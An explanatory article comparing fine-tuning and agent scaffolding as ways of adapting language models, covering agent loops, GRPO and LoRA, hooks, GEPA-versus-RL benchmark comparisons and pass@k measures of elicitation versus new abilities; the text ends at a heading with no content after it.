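# Fine-tuning and agent scaffolding compared as ways of adapting AI systems to tasks

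## What do fine-tuning and scaffolding each change?

Fine-tuning and scaffolding are two ways of adapting a general-purpose language model to a particular job. Fine-tuning continues the model's training, which changes the numbers inside it, called weights. Scaffolding changes the model's instructions, the tools and records it can use, and the ordinary code that connects these, without changing the weights. A company that wants a model to process invoices or repair software can use either or both, and the choice affects how well the system works, what it costs and how easily people can check it.

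### The model and the loop around it

A language model is a mathematical function. Lee, Kim and Ryu's *Before You Build a Multi-Agent System* describes it as a mapping from a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) to a probability for each possible next token. Given "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Software picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the function again, repeating until the answer is complete. Training sets the values of the function's weights, or parameters, which are adjustable numbers, often many billions of them. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the function keeps nothing from one call to the next.

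Any information the model needs about the task must therefore be in the prompt, the text it is given on each call. The context window is the maximum number of tokens, input and output combined, that one call can hold.

An agent is a model and its scaffold working together in several steps towards a goal. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, facts about the working environment and the user's request. The model outputs either a message to the user, which ends the turn, or a tool call, which is structured text that names a tool and its arguments, such as a command to list the files in a folder. The model cannot run the tool itself, so scaffold code reads the call, carries it out, appends the result to the prompt and calls the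 model again. This cycle is called the agent loop, and it may repeat hundreds of times in a single turn. When the accumulated text grows too long for the context window, Codex replaces it with a shorter version.

At each step of the agent loop, the weights determine how likely the model is to open a file, ask a question, declare the job finished or produce any other output, given that exact prompt. The scaffold determines nearly everything before and after the output, including what the prompt contains, which tools it describes, whether a tool call runs or waits for a person's approval, how much of the result goes into the next prompt, and when the loop stops. An output that is harmless in one scaffold can therefore be destructive in another.

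### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Supervised fine-tuning starts from examples of the desired output. For each example the training procedure checks how probable the model made each desired token, given the tokens before it, and nudges the weights to raise that probability. The quantity it tries to make small, averaged over the examples, is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

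where θ stands for the weights, x for the prompt and y_t for the t-th token of the desired output. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so the pressure is greatest where the model would have written something else.

Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no worked answers, only a way to score attempts. One complete attempt at a task is a rollout. An answer key, a set of software tests or a second model gives each rollout a reward. GRPO, a common RL method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples a group of G rollouts on the same problem and rates each against the rest:

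$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i and A_i is its "advantage". Training makes the tokens in a rollout more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure 0, and two of eight rollouts succeed, each success gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58.

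If all eight attempts in a group succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model solves a problem one time in twenty, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no success. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) works through this effect in detail and puts the share of groups that provide no training signal at 44% across 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates. RL therefore uses many rollouts and depends on the model succeeding at least occasionally.

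*DeepSeekMath* also describes supervised fine-tuning and GRPO in the same terms. Both adjust the model's weights to change the probability of some text. In supervised fine-tuning, the text comes from a dataset, and training raises the probability of every example with equal strength. In GRPO, the text comes from the model's own attempts, and training can raise or lower its probability. The original GRPO recipe also adds a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. The drift is measured by KL divergence, which is how far the trained model's output probabilities have moved from the copy's.

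Either kind of training can update all the weights or only a small addition to them. Training only an addition takes far fewer resources, and the best-known way to do it is LoRA. *LoRA* (2021) froze the original weight matrices and trained two thin matrices, B and A, beside each matrix W it adapted, so that a layer computes with W + BA instead of W. A 4,096 by 4,096 W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a B and an A of width eight hold 65,536 in total. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, LoRA trained up to 10,000 times fewer values and used a third of the memory, without slowing the finished model. LoRA still counts as fine-tuning because it changes the function itself. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods change the weight matrices in structurally different ways, so a result from one may not hold for the other.

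### What a scaffold consists of

Scaffolds vary widely in size. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) examines the source code of eleven, nearly all for programming. The smallest, Mini-SWE-Agent, has about 100 lines of code, which contain a loop, a prompt template, one tool that runs shell commands, a list of past messages, and limits on cost and steps. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has 43 tools, a permission system and a range of plug-ins.

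Standing instructions, examples of finished work, retrieval, and memory are parts of a scaffold that work only by adding text to the prompt. A frozen model's use of examples or facts in its prompt is called in-context learning. Retrieval searches a collection of documents and adds the passages it finds to the prompt. Memory carries notes from one session to the next. In Claude Code, a person writes some of these notes and the model writes others, so a scaffold can change during use without a person editing it.

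All this text influences the model's output but does not guarantee it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code treats written instructions as context, and users who want to block an action regardless of what the model decides should use a hook. Gertler, Novelli and Floridi (2026) likewise argue in *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* that a mandatory check needs a control outside the model's discretion.

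Tools and hooks supply such controls. A model can't write files if the scaffold gives it no tool that can do so, directly or indirectly. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) recommends leaving out a dangerous tool over relying on permission checks, because a model that sees the tool in its list may keep producing arguments for using it. A hook is ordinary code that runs at a fixed point in the loop, often just before a tool call, and can block or change the action. Scaffolds may also include sub-agents, which have their own prompts and tools, do part of a job and return a result.

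Many sources from 2026 say "harness" for all of this. Others distinguish "harness" from "scaffolding" but disagree on the difference. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* uses "scaffolding" for the assembly that happens before the first prompt and "harness" for what runs afterwards. Barbaste and colleagues use "scaffold" for the structural code and "harness" for the finished product that contains it. In Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), the scaffolding is what the model works from, such as its instructions and tool descriptions, and the harness is the code that drives the loop. Gertler and colleagues use one word for the whole layer, since in practice agents keep rebuilding their prompts and tool lists while they run. The distinction doesn't affect a comparison with fine-tuning, because both words name things outside the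 weights. An evaluation harness is separate test software that runs a model or agent through a fixed set of tasks and records the scores.

### One system, two searches

A single formula covers both methods. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, a paper on a prompt optimiser, describe an AI system as prompts, control code and weights that together turn a task into an output. Writing S for the scaffold and θ for the weights, the aim is

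$$\max_{S,\,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\,S,\theta),\,m)\,\big]$$

The system Φ receives a task x from 𝒯, the range of tasks it will meet. The metric μ scores its output from 0 to 1 against the marking information m, such as a correct answer or a set of tests. The best system is the pair of scaffold and weights with the highest expected score. Agrawal and colleagues search only over prompts and weights and keep the control code fixed. Letting S include code, tools and memory extends the formula to the whole scaffold.

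Fine-tuning searches over the model's weights θ while holding the scaffold S fixed, and scaffold optimisation does the reverse. Scaffold optimisation is called prompt optimisation when only the prompts change. Owen Cotton-Barratt drew much the same contrast in 2023, with human oversight in mind.

Fine-tuning adjusts weights, which are continuous numbers, so a trainer with access to them can use calculus to work out which way to move each one. A scaffold consists of words and code, which have no gradient, so a person or another model proposes an edit, runs the agent on some tasks and keeps the edit if the score improves. Searching for weights and a scaffold separately may not find the best pair, since an instruction that helped the old weights may do nothing for the new ones. Both searches optimize only the metric μ, so if μ ignores a company's spending rules, neither search rewards the agent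 for following them.

### An agent that misses a spending limit

Suppose a firm runs an agent that files staff expense claims. It reads a receipt, fills in a form and calls a submission tool with the amount, category and, if needed, a manager's approval code. Company policy requires approval for any meal above £50, but the agent keeps submitting dinners at £60 or £70 with the approval field empty.

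The easiest fix is to add a sentence to the standing instructions that tells the model to obtain approval before filing any meal above £50. This leaves the weights unchanged but adds the sentence to every prompt, which makes the model more likely to request approval. The firm has to run tests to find out how much more likely. If someone deletes the sentence, the old behaviour comes back.

A hook acts on the model's output. Before the submission tool runs, a few lines of code compare the amount with 50 and check the approval field. If a required approval is missing, they block the call and return the reason. The model is as likely as before to produce the faulty call on its first try, because its weights and opening prompt have not changed, but the claim never reaches the finance system. The reason for the block then enters the prompt, and the model will probably request approval next.

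The code now enforces the limit reliably, but only on what it inspects. It would miss two £35 claims for one £70 dinner, a receipt that the agent misread as £48, or a claim that the agent e-mailed using another tool. Anthropic's guide to hooks describes similar gaps in Claude Code. A hook on the file-editing tools does not catch changes the agent makes to a file through a shell command, and if a hook script fails with an ordinary error, the action goes ahead.

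The third repair is training. The firm takes 500 past claims, corrects those that broke the rule so that each record shows the request for approval, and fine-tunes the model on them. This changes the model's weights, or adds LoRA weights to them, and leaves the prompt and code as they were. If the training worked, the agent asks for approval without being told to. But because the rule isn't written down in the prompt or code, the firm can find out what the model learned only by testing it. If every corrected example happened to be a dinner in London, the model may have learned to seek approval for dinners, or for expenses in London. With RL, the firm would score finished claims instead of correcting them, and if the agent never asked for approval in a group of eight attempts, there would be nothing to reinforce.

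Training can also disrupt behaviour that has nothing to do with expenses. In severe cases, called catastrophic forgetting, a model loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. *DeepSeekMath* reports an example in a small model of 1.3 billion weights. The model solved 25.0% of a standard set of programming problems after training on code, but 12.2% after training on a further 150 billion tokens of mathematics. Five hundred expense claims are much less data, but the firm would still want to re-test the agent's other work.

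When the firm later raises the limit to £75, someone changes one number in the instruction or the hook. To update the trained model, the firm has to retrain it on new examples or give it an instruction that conflicts with its earlier training.

### Cases near the line

Retrieval is a form of scaffolding, although it can give a system new knowledge, as training does. Lee and colleagues class it as a change to the input because the language model stays frozen. If the expense agent looked up the limit in a staff handbook before each claim, it would apply any new limit once the handbook was updated. The search component may have its own weights, and training them changes the search but not the language model.

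"Soft" prompts are harder to classify. A model first converts each token of a prompt into a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of such lists that need not correspond to any words. Training adjusts these lists on examples while the model's own weights stay fixed, and the system puts them in front of the real prompt. A soft prompt sits where a prompt does, but it behaves like θ in the formula and belongs with LoRA, because it consists of continuous numbers learned in training, requires access to the model's internals, and can't be read or corrected by hand.

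Context distillation, a third technique, uses a scaffold to produce data for fine-tuning. It trains a model to behave without a prompt as it did with the prompt. The expense firm would run the agent with the £50 sentence in its prompt, collect the claims it got right, remove the sentence from those records, train the model on them, and then delete the sentence from the live prompt. The result is a fine-tuned model, because its weights have changed and the scaffold is back to its original state, although the training data came from a better scaffold.

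*EvoIn* (Dou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) follows this route with whole decision procedures, first developing them in the harness and then training them into the model. The training records need careful cleaning, because a model trained on records that still referred to the improved harness went on citing instructions and tools that no longer existed.

### How much training a frozen model already has

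A frozen model is one whose weights nobody changes during the adaptation in question. It is rarely an untouched one. Developers first train on large text collections and then put the model through post-training, which consists largely of the fine-tuning methods described above. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, went through supervised fine-tuning, RL, more supervised fine-tuning and more RL before release, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Between the first of those stages and the last, its score on a test of following instructions rose from 71.7% to 83.3%. Its pass@1 on a mathematics competition, meaning its average accuracy over single attempts, rose from 59.0% to 79.8%. (Pass@k, a related measure, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.)

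The instruction in the expense example can work largely because earlier fine-tuning made the model responsive to instructions. Some of what a later prompt or training run achieves may also be elicitation, which means getting the model to show more often an ability it already has. Gertler and colleagues note that developers also post-train models together with particular harnesses, so a model may already be fitted to certain tools and formats when a firm starts using it. The firm is then choosing between more fine-tuning and more scaffolding for a system that already has a great deal of both.

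## Which improves task performance more in direct comparisons?

Neither method wins consistently. Fine-tuning did better in comparisons from 2022 and 2023. Prompt optimisation did better than fine-tuning with reinforcement learning (RL) in a prominent 2025 comparison, but related work by some of the same researchers suggests that better-tuned RL might have narrowed the gap.

### Early comparisons, 2022 and 2023

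In 2022 a common alternative to fine-tuning was to put a few solved examples in the prompt. *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning* (Liu, Tam and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on nine sets of classification and multiple-choice questions. The researchers fine-tuned T0, a model with 11 billion weights, on 20 to 70 examples per dataset, training only small vectors that rescale values inside the model. The fine-tuned model scored 72.4%. GPT-3, a model 16 times larger, scored 66.6% with the same number of examples in its prompt. Training for one dataset took about half an hour on a single processor and cost about $2.

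Unlike GPT-3, however, T0 had already gone through post-training on a large mixture of other tasks. It scored 66.9% with no examples and no further training, which already matched GPT-3, and fine-tuning added 5.5 points. Putting examples in T0's prompt lowered its score, so the study doesn't compare fine-tuning with a strong prompted version of the same model.

*FireAct* (Chen, Shu and colleagues, 2023) compared prompting with fine-tuning for agents that use ReAct, a simple scaffold in which the model writes down a thought, runs a web search, reads the result and repeats. The researchers fine-tuned smaller models on 500 records of GPT-4 successfully answering questions in this scaffold. They tested the models on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. Llama-2-7B, a small open model, answered 14.8% correctly when prompted with examples and 26.2% after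 fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 went from 31.4% to 39.2%. Prompted GPT-4 scored higher than both, at 42.0%.

That study used the same base model for both methods, but the fine-tuned models learned from 500 records of a stronger model's work, while the prompted models saw only a few examples. *FireAct* also reports that the Llama models could not learn even the format from 100 or 200 records. *Towards Uncertainty-Aware Language Agent* (2024) repeated the experiment with records that ChatGPT had produced. On HotpotQA, an agent fine-tuned on 162 of these records scored 27.8%, while an agent with six examples in its prompt scored roughly 32%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, an agent fine-tuned on 283 records scored about five points higher than the prompted agent.

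### How GEPA rewrites prompts

GEPA, the prompt optimiser that Agrawal and colleagues introduced in 2025, does much more than insert examples. It has a language model read records of the system's failures and write better instructions. It needs a working system with plain prompts, a set of training tasks and a separate set of validation tasks. A candidate is one complete set of prompts for the system. The pool of candidates at first holds only the original, and each round goes as follows:

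1. GEPA picks a candidate from the pool and one of its prompts to revise.
2. It runs the candidate on three training tasks and records the reasoning, tool calls and results.
3. An evaluation function scores each run and adds written feedback, such as a list of documents that a search missed.
4. A language model reads the prompt, the records, the scores and the feedback, and writes a new version of the prompt.
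5. GEPA runs the revised system on the same three tasks and discards the revision if the score has not improved.
6. If the score has improved, GEPA tests the new candidate on every validation task and adds it to the pool.

When the budget of rollouts runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The choice of candidate in step 1 has a large effect. GEPA considers only candidates that have or share the best score on at least one validation task. It drops any that another candidate matches or beats on every task and beats on at least one. It then picks one of the rest at random, favouring those that lead on more tasks. A prompt with a mediocre average can therefore survive if it solves a few tasks that the others fail. On four tasks, GEPA with this rule raised the average score by 12.4 points. When it always revised the best candidate so far, the gain was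 6.1 points, because the search tended to get stuck on one early improvement.

The resulting prompts can be long and specific. One system for HotpotQA searches once, summarises the results and then writes a second search query. Its original prompt for the second query named only the inputs and the output. GEPA's version, written for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, includes an instruction to target what the first search missed. For example, if the summary covers the population of a small parish but the question is about the wider region, the second query should be about the region.

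### GEPA against GRPO

Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO on Qwen3 8B, a small open model from Alibaba, over six tasks. GEPA averaged 54.85, GRPO 48.91 and the unmodified system 45.23. GRPO used 24,000 rollouts for each task.

| Task | Unmodified | GRPO | GEPA | GEPA's rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions across several articles) | 42.33 | 43.33 | 62.33 | 6,871 |
| IFBench (exact instructions about an answer's form) | 36.90 | 35.88 | 38.61 | 3,593 |
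| HoVer (finding the articles needed to check a claim) | 35.33 | 38.67 | 52.33 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (using an outside model without leaking private details) | 80.82 | 86.66 | 91.85 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.33 | 38.00 | 32.00 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math (mixed mathematics) | 48.70 | 51.26 | 51.95 | 1,839 |

Nearly all of GEPA's lead comes from its large advantage on HotpotQA and HoVer, two multi-step search tasks that use almost the same program. Neither method clearly wins on the other four tasks, where GEPA averages 53.6 and GRPO 53.0. The gap on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one question on a test of about 120. GRPO's six-point lead on AIME-2025 amounts to only nine answers out of 150, from five attempts at each of 30 problems.

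### Was the RL baseline well tuned?

GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA and lost one on IFBench, after 24,000 rollouts on each. IFBench may be a special case, because its test uses kinds of instruction that do not appear in the training tasks, so a model could improve in training without improving on the test. That explanation does not apply to HotpotQA, where either RL had little to learn from the task or the run was poorly configured.

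The training setup was reasonable but modest. Training ran for 500 steps, each using four tasks with 12 rollouts per task, and updated only LoRA weights. Agrawal and colleagues manually tried several values for the learning rate, the penalty on drift from the original model, and the limit on the size of each update.

Ziems, Soylu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence on whether RL could have done better, in *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs*. They wrote the GRPO code that the GEPA study used, and several of them worked on both papers. They compared GRPO with MIPROv2, an older prompt optimiser that selects both instructions and examples, on three tasks using two 8-billion-parameter models. GRPO, run for 750 steps, raised the average score from 66.3 to 71.2, while MIPROv2 raised it to 70.0. GRPO scored higher on three of the six combinations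 of model and task, MIPROv2 scored higher on two, and they tied on one.

Ziems and colleagues used GRPO to raise Qwen3 8B's score on HoVer from 60.6 to 71.0. In the GEPA study, GRPO gained just over three points with the same model and task. The scores are not directly comparable, because Ziems and colleagues used a longer search program, a different measure of success and 500 training examples instead of 150. They then reached 75.3 by grouping the rollouts differently, changing the training objective, and tuning the group and batch sizes. That gain of over four points came from a better training recipe alone, on the kind of task where GEPA's lead is largest, but it would not by itself close GEPA's 13.7-point lead on HoVer. On PUPA, GRPO gained between five and six points in both studies, which suggests that the GEPA study's RL runs worked properly even if they fell short of the best RL could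 do.

LoRA may also have held GRPO back. In *FireAct*, Llama-2-7B scored 30.2% on HotpotQA when all its weights were trained and 26.2% with LoRA, although both used supervised fine-tuning rather than GRPO. Agrawal and colleagues checked this by training all of Qwen3 8B's weights with GRPO on a simplified version of HoVer with two searches, and GEPA's lead stayed about the same. LoRA therefore probably doesn't explain GEPA's lead on HoVer, but they checked only that task.

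The length of training matters too. Tiwari, Sareen and colleagues (2026) ran RL for up to 1,500 steps and concluded that prompt optimisation alone typically cannot match RL. GEPA's first author also co-wrote the paper, *Learning, Fast and Slow*.

### Tests of GEPA in 2026

Other researchers have since tested GEPA, often in papers that propose a competing method. They generally confirm that it can improve a system, but the gains depend heavily on the task and the budget.

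Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *p1*, found that GEPA improved Qwen3-4B, an even smaller model, on IFBench but not on AIME. They offer a statistical explanation. Suppose an optimiser compares N prompts on one question by sampling M answers with each, and prompt n has a true success rate of p_n. If avg stands for the average over all N prompts, the measured scores will differ from one another with an expected variance of

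$$\frac{1}{M}\Big(1-\frac{1}{N}\Big)\,\mathrm{avg}\big[p_n(1-p_n)\big] \;+\; \mathrm{avg}\big[(p_n-\bar p)^2\big]$$

where p̄ is the average success rate. The first term is luck in the sampled answers and the second is real difference between the prompts. If one prompt succeeds 50% of the time and another 54%, ten answers from each will not reveal which is better, because luck alone typically moves each score by about 16 points. On IFBench the real differences were larger than the luck, and on AIME they were smaller.

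Adding more AIME problems didn't help, because different problems favoured different prompts and the differences cancelled out. When Gao and colleagues ran their own RL-based prompt search on just two well-chosen problems, they found a prompt that improved scores and that the search over the full set had missed. In the original study, GEPA gained nearly five points on AIME and under two on IFBench, so the pattern is not universal.

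Some of GEPA's gains come from better formatting. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) applied it to a DeepSeek model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. A prompt written by hand gained only two points, which could have been chance. GEPA's prompt told the model to output only the final answer and to follow the answer key's conventions, such as exact values instead of decimals. This turned some near-misses into correct answers. The improvement is useful to anyone whose software has to read the answers, but not all of it reflects better mathematics. The result comes from a single optimisation run, so it doesn't show how much GEPA's results vary between runs.

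GEPA also needs a minimum budget of calls. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), which presents a rival optimiser, 15 of 21 GEPA runs limited to 250 calls returned the five-word starting prompt unchanged. At 1,000 calls, the share of runs that did so fell to 5%.

Simpler searches can do as well as GEPA. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) replaced GEPA's evolutionary procedure with a single ReAct agent that edits the prompt. On five business tasks involving tools, the agent clearly beat GEPA on three, by 4 to 19 points, and lost on one by 10. GEPA's success therefore seems to come more from having a capable model revise the prompt than from its particular algorithm.

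*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) combines the two methods by using GRPO to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write prompts for a second, frozen model. The trained model's prompts beat GEPA's on two of three benchmarks, although GEPA used a much stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to revise its prompts. On the third, a planning test, GEPA scored 50.8% and the trained prompt writer 46.6%. RL can therefore improve a system without changing the weights of the model that does the task.

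These studies compare ways of finding prompts without training the task model, so they can't settle whether GEPA beats RL. Wahi's *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a study that does train it, Chang and Chen's *Naive Prompt Optimization* (2026). In that study, a simple prompt search was competitive overall, but GRPO was better on some tasks. Wahi separates three possible reasons for a method to win, which final scores alone cannot distinguish: it can produce behaviour that the other cannot, it searches more efficiently, or it receives more informative feedback.

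### What a fair comparison has to hold equal

To isolate the effect of the method, a study has to give both methods the same data, feedback, compute, base model and tuning effort. The GEPA study meets some of these conditions better than others.

GRPO and GEPA had the same training tasks (150 for HotpotQA) but used the validation tasks differently. GRPO used them only to decide when to stop training. GEPA ran most of its rollouts on them and, throughout its search, used the score on each task to choose which prompts to develop further. It had no access to the text of those tasks.

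The choice of training tasks also matters. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) controls for it well by using the same problems for GRPO and for rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model trains on its own correct answers. GRPO was 8 to 11 points more accurate on the test whether or not it used more rollouts, so extra sampling did not explain its advantage. GRPO scored 77.8% after training on a curated set of problems and 74.3% after training on easy ones. A comparison with fine-tuning can therefore shift by several points depending on the fine-tuning method and the training problems.

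The GEPA study gave the two methods unequal feedback. GRPO received one number per rollout, while GEPA received the same number with a written explanation. On HotpotQA and HoVer, the two tasks where GEPA won by the most, the explanation listed the documents the search still had to find. Written feedback can't fully explain GEPA's lead, though, because MIPROv2 relies on scores without it and still beat GRPO by 12.0 points on HotpotQA and 8.7 on HoVer. Richer feedback is also a real advantage of prompt optimisation, since a language model can read an error message and standard GRPO has no way to use one. A comparison meant to show which method to use in practice should therefore give GEPA the written feedback, but one meant to explain why GEPA wins should also test it with scores alone.

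Rollouts are a poor unit for comparing compute. The GEPA paper's headline figure of up to 35 times fewer rollouts comes from IFBench, where GRPO ended below its starting score. It divides all 24,000 of GRPO's rollouts by the 678 that GEPA had used when it found its best prompt. Comparing total budgets gives a ratio between 3.4 and 13. Rollout counts also leave out GRPO's weight updates and GEPA's calls to the model that rewrites prompts. In the study by Ziems and colleagues, GRPO took about 37 GPU-hours on average and MIPROv2 took 1.4. Prompt optimisation is more likely to come out ahead when researchers give both methods the same budget than when they let each run until it stops improving.

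Both methods used the same base model, Qwen3 8B, but it was small. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA on GPT-4.1 Mini, where it gained 12.2 points on average, compared with 9.6 on Qwen3 8B. They did not run GRPO on GPT-4.1 Mini, whose weights are closed. A stronger model may follow detailed instructions better, which helps GEPA, but it also succeeds more often on hard tasks, which gives RL more successes to reinforce. The Qwen3 8B results do not show which effect would be larger in a stronger model.

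Equal tuning effort is the hardest condition to meet, because researchers know their own method best and have more reason to improve it. This applies to the developers of both GEPA and the rival optimisers. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay Off?* (2026), which compares different scaffolds, keeps each scaffold's code fixed and uses GEPA to tune all the prompts within the same maximum budget. But on AMC, another mathematics competition, GEPA could not improve on the starting prompts, so the researchers used a prompt written by hand instead.

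## Does either method give a model new abilities?

Most of the gain from either method is elicitation, meaning that the model succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve occasionally. Both methods can also enable a model to do new tasks, most clearly when they supply information it did not have.

*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts elicitation, a term also common in safety testing, with "expansion", or success on tasks that the system had never solved. An average score can't distinguish the two, because a model whose accuracy doubles may have become more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve or started solving new ones. The difference matters for any method that learns from successful attempts, such as RL.

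### Counting tasks solved at least once

Pass@k, the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts, makes the difference visible. Making exactly k attempts would give a noisy estimate, so researchers make a larger number n, count the successes c, and calculate for each task

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of possible sets of k attempts that contain no success. Suppose a system solves a task in three of ten attempts. Of the 45 possible pairs of attempts, 21 contain only failures, so pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or about 53%. If fewer than k attempts failed, every set of k attempts contains a success and pass@k is 100%. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

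Suppose System A always solves one of two tasks and never solves the other, so its pass@1 and pass@10 are both 50%. System B solves each task 30% of the time, so its pass@1 is 30%. The chance that ten attempts at a task all fail is 0.7 to the power of ten, or about 3%, so B's pass@10 is about 97%. B overtakes A at two attempts, with 51%. A is therefore the better choice for a user who needs one answer, but B is better if the user can easily check ten.

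Pass@k gives full credit for a single success, so a high value does not show that a system is reliable. Similarly, "never solved" means only "not solved in n attempts". A system that solves a task once in a thousand tries will fail all of 64 attempts about 94% of the time. If it then succeeds in a second batch of 64, it may seem to have gained a new ability.

### Optimised scaffolds on the same model

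Kim and colleagues used this measure to test Meta-Harness, a scaffold optimiser. Its coding agent reads earlier versions of a scaffold's code, their scores and records of their runs, then writes new versions. Each search could produce up to 40 new versions. The researchers compared the original and optimised scaffolds on the same model, and compared both with a stronger reference, which was the original scaffold with a larger model or more reasoning.

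The contrast is greatest on LawBench, where the system has to name the criminal charges in a legal case. The models were GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B, open models from OpenAI with about 20 and 120 billion weights.

| System on LawBench | pass@1 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| 20B model, original scaffold | 18.86% | 53% |
| 20B model, optimised scaffold | 44.00% | 56% |
| 120B model, original scaffold | 27.95% | 60% |
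| 120B model, optimised scaffold | 38.66% | 59% |

On a single attempt, the optimised 20B system beats the 120B model with its original scaffold by 16.05 points. It falls behind when each system gets 11 attempts, and trails by four points at 64. The larger model could solve more of the cases given enough attempts, but was less likely to succeed on any one attempt.

The original 20B system solved 53 of the test's 100 tasks at least once. The optimised system solved 49 of those and seven others, but failed the remaining four. The 49 shared tasks account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points gained at pass@1, so most of the improvement is elicitation. The seven new tasks added 4.64 points, which means that the system solved them in about two thirds of its attempts with the new scaffold. It had failed all 64 attempts at each with the old one, so the new solutions were not all luck.

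The net gain of three tasks is less certain. The optimised scaffold builds a memory from labelled examples and normally rebuilds it each time the test is repeated. When Kim and colleagues built the memory once and reused it, pass@1 barely changed, but pass@64 dropped back to 53%.

The optimised 20B system also fell below the 120B model at pass@64 on two other classification tasks. Pass@64 is a weak measure for one of these, Symptom2Disease, because the task is to choose one of 22 diagnoses. A program that guessed at random would get about 95% of the cases right at least once in 64 attempts, which is roughly what all the systems scored. LawBench is harder to guess because an answer can combine several charges.

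Kim and colleagues also tested systems that gather information or act over several steps. On HotpotQA, they optimised scaffolds for Qwen3-8B and used Qwen3-32B as the reference. On AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated applications, they used GPT-OSS-120B throughout and ran the reference at a higher reasoning setting. Across all tasks, the optimised systems came close to their references or passed them. On the tasks the benchmarks label as hard, none scored higher than its reference at any number of attempts.

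| Hard tasks, pass@128 | Original scaffold | Optimised scaffolds | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.73% | 70.73–73.17% | 78.05% |
| AppWorld | 82.54% | 88.89–92.06% | 92.06% |

These subsets are small, with about 41 HotpotQA questions and 63 AppWorld tasks, judging by the percentages. On HotpotQA, optimisation therefore let the 8B model solve at most one more hard question, and the 32B model solved two or three more than the optimised 8B model. On AppWorld, optimisation let the model solve four to six more tasks than it could with the original scaffold, but letting it reason for longer achieved as much.

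Concentrating the search on hard questions raised the 8B model's pass@1 on hard HotpotQA questions from 56.88% to 59.28%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.51%. Its pass@128 stayed at 73.17%, so it did not solve more of these questions when given 128 attempts at each.

In one contrary result, GPT-OSS-20B with an optimised scaffold reached 89.00% on HotpotQA as a whole at pass@128, while GPT-OSS-120B with the original scaffold reached 85.33%. A scaffold can therefore sometimes give a small model wider coverage than a model six times its size.

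The number of questions a model appears able to solve also depends on how its answers are marked. HotpotQA's usual rule accepts only an exact match with the reference answer. Under that rule, the 32B model scored below the 8B model, partly because it answered in full sentences such as "Marcy Playground was formed first." Kim and colleagues therefore used a more lenient test, which required the response to contain the reference answer and a language model to confirm that the response was correct. Under the exact-match rule, a scaffold that only shortened the answers could have appeared to solve new questions.

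### A better search query

One HotpotQA question shows how a scaffold can extend what a system can do. Answering it required information about the producer of the film *Blow Out*. The original scaffold had the same two-search design as the system that GEPA improved, and its second query largely repeated the question. In 128 attempts, it never retrieved the article on the producer, George Litto, and the system finally reported that the sources did not mention a producer.

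The optimised scaffold used the second search to look up what the first had identified. It found the article in 125 of 128 attempts and answered correctly in 122. GEPA's rewritten prompt had made a similar fix.

More attempts with the old scaffold would probably not have helped, because the necessary text never reached the prompt. The model's weights were the same in both cases, and the model could use the article once it was in the prompt. The new scaffold gave the system an ability it had lacked, without changing what the model could do with a given text.

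A scaffold has less scope to extend what a model can do when the prompt already contains all the information the task needs. Kim and colleagues suggest this as one reason their optimised systems kept up with the stronger references better on HotpotQA and AppWorld than on classification. The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks also differ in other ways.

### The same dispute about reinforcement learning

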